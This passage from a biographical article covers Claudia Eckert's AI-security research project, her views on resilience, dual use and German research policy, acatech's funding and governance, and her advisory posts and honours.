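AISEC was already leading AIgenCY (short for "Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI in Cybersecurity"), a research project on the same questions. The project's partners were the research centre CISPA, the Free University of Berlin, the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha and BIFOLD, an AI institute at TU Berlin. According to BIFOLD's *Project Launch AIgenCY*, the federal research ministry provided €5 million over three years.

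The partners planned a laboratory to test generative AI in realistic situations, with a focus on threats to critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. They wanted to study AI-written malware and find defences against it, detect automated fraud and disinformation early, and explain how models reach their decisions. They also planned work on watermarks, hidden marks that help trace where data came from. These were aims at the launch, and BIFOLD reports no results.

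Eckert discussed AI and security in *Das ganze Innovations-Ökosystem braucht einen Ruck*, a February 2026 interview with *Akademie Aktuell*, the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. She named AI first among the key technologies because it reaches into everything. She also said that absolute security does not exist, because somebody can attack any system that people can use. In her view, the aim should be resilience, which means containing an attack, keeping basic services running and recovering quickly.

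In the same interview she called the term "dual use" outdated, because almost everything in computer science has both civilian and military uses. She wants researchers to consider early on what would happen if someone misused their work, and accepts that some projects need secrecy. She would concentrate such work in dedicated centres, because she doesn't think every scientist can or should deal with these questions.

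On 1 July 2025 Eckert became co-chair, with Germany's federal research minister, of the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national network of about 200 AI experts. The network reserves that seat for acatech's president, but she had belonged to its working group on security, privacy, law and ethics since 2017 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). In June 2026 she chaired a committee meeting on the government's plans for AI (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026).

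Neither the discussion paper nor the interview deals with loss of control over advanced AI, in which a system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. The paper calls for "controllable" models, meaning models whose data, answers and operation an organisation can check. The autonomous agents it describes are tools used by human attackers. Eckert signed the foreword to a progress report by Plattform Lernende Systeme that includes a short explainer on artificial general intelligence, but the explainer is the network's own text. None of this shows whether she considers loss of control a serious danger, a remote one or a question for other specialists.

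## Advisory posts, honours and the acatech presidency

Eckert's main post since she left AISEC has been the presidency of acatech. The academy began in 2002 as a council for the engineering sciences and took its present form in 2007. It has its head office in Munich and smaller offices in Berlin and Brussels.

### What acatech does and who pays for it

acatech is partly a learned society and partly an advisory office. Its more than 700 members are researchers, mostly from engineering and the natural sciences, who give their time for free. Over 100 companies and research organisations belong to a separate Senate. The academy's paid staff help them to produce studies and recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

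Most of acatech's funding is public. According to acatech's *Transparency*, the federal government, the 16 states together and Bavaria alone each provide a third of the core grant, so Bavaria contributes both on its own and as one of the states. The grant was €3.75 million in 2021. Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation's *Gemeinsame institutionelle Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2025 (Soll)* lists a planned amount of €6.3 million for 2025.

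The academy's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Deutsche Akademie der Technikwissenschaften e. V. (acatech)* (2024), lists about €13.5 million in project funding from the federal and state governments for 2022, more than three times that year's core grant. Private sources supplied only €1.16 million of its €21.1 million budget in 2023, according to Euro-CASE's *Member Academies*, a directory of European engineering academies. The companies in the Senate therefore have little financial influence over acatech. Governments have more, because the academy had 212 staff in 2023 and could not have paid them from the core grant. Its mandate is to give independent advice, but it depends on continuing project funding from the governments it advises.

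One of the two presidents comes from science and the other from industry. Together with the managing director, they form the Management Board, which legally represents the academy. A larger Executive Board sets the strategy. The academy's members elect up to 12 people to this board and the Senate elects up to six, so researchers can outvote industry.

### Election and term of office

Eckert became a member of acatech in 2010 and joined its Executive Board in 2014. The board unanimously elected her president in May 2025, according to TUM's *Claudia Eckert becomes President of the National Academy of Science and Engineering* (2025).

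That July she succeeded Jan Wörner, an engineer who had led the European Space Agency and, before that, TU Darmstadt, where Eckert once held her chair. The announcements of her election give no end date. A four-year term like Wörner's would keep her in office until mid-2029, but this is only an estimate, since Thomas Weber, the industry-side president when she took office, completed his term after about three years.

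Siegfried Russwurm replaced Weber on 1 April 2026. He was on the board of Siemens until 2017 and president of the Federation of German Industries from 2021 to 2024, and he chairs the supervisory boards of thyssenkrupp and Voith, according to acatech (2026). Eckert has spent her career in universities and Fraunhofer institutes, so Russwurm brings contacts in heavy industry that she is less likely to have.

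### Her programme for German competitiveness

When the board elected her, Eckert said she wanted to make Germany more competitive by strengthening acatech as a link between scientific invention and economic innovation. She has been more specific since taking office, mainly in her comments on the Hightech Agenda, the federal government's programme for key technologies.

The research ministry has set aside €18 billion for the agenda from 2025 to 2029. In *Innovation policy*, an opinion piece for VDE's magazine, Eckert (2026) welcomed the money but argued that politicians cannot create innovation themselves. In her view, they should provide computing capacity, make data easier to use and give companies room to experiment. Companies already account for more than two-thirds of German spending on research and development, and she wants public money to encourage more private investment.

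She also argued for patience with fusion power plants and widely useful quantum computers, which still need years of research. She expects that work to yield products companies can sell along the way. Her claim that intensive research into key technologies "always pays off" in the long term is too strong, because some research programmes fail. It also sets no time limit, so nobody could show that a programme had not paid off.

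Her sharpest criticism is of how Germany funds research. In the February interview with Akademie Aktuell, she called the innovation system too rigid and blamed bureaucracy, federalism and endless overlapping responsibilities. A typical project runs for three years and ends at technology readiness level 4 of 9, which means the technology works in the laboratory but is still far from the market. She would start projects faster, evaluate them sooner and stop those that do not work, with companies involved from the beginning.

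In the same interview, Eckert said that German universities count only publications, so researchers who leave to found a company risk their academic careers. She proposed leave for founders and a way back into research afterwards. This would be cheaper than another funding programme, but acatech can't introduce it. Universities and state governments would have to change their rules on hiring and leave.

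Her two demands are difficult to combine. Faster cancellation suits a software project, where a year is often enough to see whether an idea works. But she expects a fusion plant to take 30 or 40 years, and a strict early review could easily end such a programme before it could produce results. The government would need a way to decide which projects get more time and which get a short deadline, and Eckert has not proposed one in either text.

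She supports the agenda's general direction and choice of technologies. Her main reservation is that it overlooks less visible fields that German industry depends on, such as materials science, manufacturing and systems engineering (the design of complex machines as a whole). These are traditional subjects for an engineering academy, so acatech's members would probably benefit if the government took her advice.

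### Defence, energy and the chancellor's advisers

Under Eckert, acatech has given more attention to defence research. She is the first-named author of a study in *Innovationssystem Deutschland* on linking civilian and military innovation (Eckert, Hölzl et al., 2026). The study examines how Germany could make more use of research with military value without giving up academic freedom, international cooperation or open exchange.

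Part of the answer concerns research security, the protection of sensitive results from misuse or theft. According to the study text on idw, export controls, ethics committees and advisory offices help, but they give researchers too little guidance in the grey area between basic and applied work. Researchers often don't know how much protection a project needs, and there are too few secure places to carry it out. The study concludes that these problems and the paperwork add to an existing reluctance in universities.

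Eckert favours dedicated centres and gave as an example a new innovation centre at a former air base in Erding, near Munich, where TUM and the German Aerospace Center work with the armed forces in a protected setting. Such a centre provides secure buildings, but it is less helpful to a scientist at an ordinary university whose civilian project turns out to have a military use.

Eckert said Germany was not ready for attacks on its energy supply, transport and hospitals. She wants backup power and communications, duplicate IT systems for hospitals, and arrangements for municipal utilities to take over from one another. Operators often reject such measures because of the cost, and she did not say who should pay.

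Energy Systems of the Future (ESYS) is a joint advisory project of acatech, the national science academy Leopoldina and the union of regional academies. Eckert is a trustee. In December 2025 the research ministry gave the project permanent status, according to acatech, Leopoldina and Akademienunion's *Wissenschaftliche Beratung zur Energiewende* (2025). The decision came during her presidency, but ESYS was already more than ten years old, so most of the credit probably belongs to others.

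acatech also coordinates the *Strategiekreis für Technologie und Innovation*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz's advisory group on technology. It met in November 2025 and again in March 2026, both times on AI and defence. The group's permanent government members are Merz, the head of his office and the ministers for economic affairs, research and finance. Eight people from science and business form its steering group.

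Eckert was not one of the eight when the government listed them in February 2026 in Deutscher Bundestag's *Arbeitsweise, Zusammensetzung und Ziele des „Strategiekreises für Technologie und Innovation“* (2026). Weber chaired the steering group, but its members serve as individuals, so his chair did not automatically pass to anyone else when he left the acatech presidency. Eckert's academy therefore helps run the government's most senior technology advice, but her own part in it appears to be indirect.

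The chancellor's group has limited power too. It makes recommendations, and the ministries decide whether to follow them. It has no duty to report to parliament, and the government keeps its working papers confidential. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which policies, if any, began there.

Eckert has a more direct role as co-chair of Plattform Lernende Systeme's steering committee. In June 2026, the committee discussed the government's AI roadmap, which has 25 milestones and aims for AI to generate a tenth of Germany's economic output by 2030. According to the platform, she pointed to the plan's detailed structure and warned that the government must consider early how its measures depend on one another. An AI computing centre, for example, is of little use to a manufacturer that has no suitable data or staff.

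### Emerita status and current posts

acatech's *Executive Board* has the most recent list of Eckert's other posts. Her entry must date from after her departure from AISEC, because it gives her as a trustee of the institute and no longer as its director. It also describes her as an Emerita of Excellence at TUM, a title for retired professors who stay active in the university. Falling Walls still calls her a professor there, which need not be a contradiction, since German professors commonly keep the title in retirement.

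Her government posts are advisory. One is on the Bavarian AI Council, which advises the state government on AI. In 2025 she also sat on the scientific advisory board of the Cyberagentur, a federal agency that commissions long-range research on cybersecurity. Her work there was unpaid and included critically evaluating research ideas, according to Cyberagentur's *Claudia Eckert elected new President of acatech*.

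The current list omits the Cyberagentur and the scientific working group of the National Cyber Security Council, for which she wrote most of the 2025 paper on AI. She may have left both, but the list also omits her ESYS post, so an omission is weak evidence that a post has ended.

Company supervisory boards have more power. Eckert sits on two, at the state-owned Bundesdruckerei Group and at the insurance company ARAG SE. The board of a company like ARAG appoints and dismisses the top managers, examines the accounts and must approve certain major decisions, but it does not run the business day to day. Bundesdruckerei has a different legal form that lets its owner, the federal government, give the managers direct instructions, so its supervisory board is less independent. Members of both boards have legal duties to the company and can be liable for damages if they neglect them.

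As a trustee of the Volkswagen Foundation, Eckert probably has more control over money than in any of her other research posts. The foundation is independent of the carmaker and funds research in all subjects. Its trustees set the funding policy and have the final say on grants, so she has a vote on which fields and projects receive support.

The trustees of AISEC have much less authority. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Advisory Board* describes their task as supporting the institute on content and strategy. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's executive board appoints them in agreement with the institute's directors. As a trustee, Eckert now advises her successors.

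Most of her remaining posts are in Munich. She is a trustee of the Deutsches Museum, the city's museum of science and technology, and chairs the Munich Security Network, an association for companies and researchers in IT security. She also helps lead the Münchner Kreis, a forum on digital change, and advises the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. Outside the city, she chairs the trustees of a national centre for equal opportunities in technology. Women are underrepresented at acatech too, where they make up 16.4% of the members that Euro-CASE counts.

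### Earlier posts

An older list, acatech's *Presidents and Management Board*, includes more than a dozen further posts. Two were on company supervisory boards, at the machine-tool maker TRUMPF and at BWI, which runs IT for the German armed forces. Neither is in the current list, so she has most likely left both, but when she served is uncertain. The older list is generally a poor guide to dates, because it was still online in this form after she became president in 2025 but includes her work for a report on the future of German computer science that appeared in 2020.

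She also served on the supervisory board of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the university council in Kassel and the computer science review board of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of basic research. Review boards compare the reports on grant applications and recommend which ones to fund, so serving on one is among the more influential kinds of committee work for a researcher.

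### Honours and academy memberships

Eckert is a member of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities as well as acatech. She is also an honorary member of the GFFT, a society that helps put research into practice. Fraunhofer AISEC listed four of her main honours when acatech elected her president, and the TUM Chair of IT Security reported a fifth, for teaching, in August 2025.

| Year | Honour | Awarded by | Stated reason |
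|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Deutschlands Digitale Köpfe ("Germany's digital minds") | Federal research ministry and German Informatics Society | Ideas and projects that advanced digital development in Germany |
| 2021 | Bavarian Order of Merit | State of Bavaria | Outstanding achievements in cybersecurity |
| 2022 | Hall of Fame of German Research | Manager Magazin | No specific reason in AISEC's notice |
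| 2023 | Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Medal | TUM | Outstanding contributions to IT security |
| 2025 | TeachInf Award | TUM | Best compulsory course in winter 2024/25 |

Her chair describes the Maier-Leibnitz Medal as TUM's highest award. All five honours are German, and two came from her own university. The stated reasons for them are broad and include no particular discovery or paper. Only the TeachInf Award was for a specific piece of work, a course from a term when she was also running AISEC.
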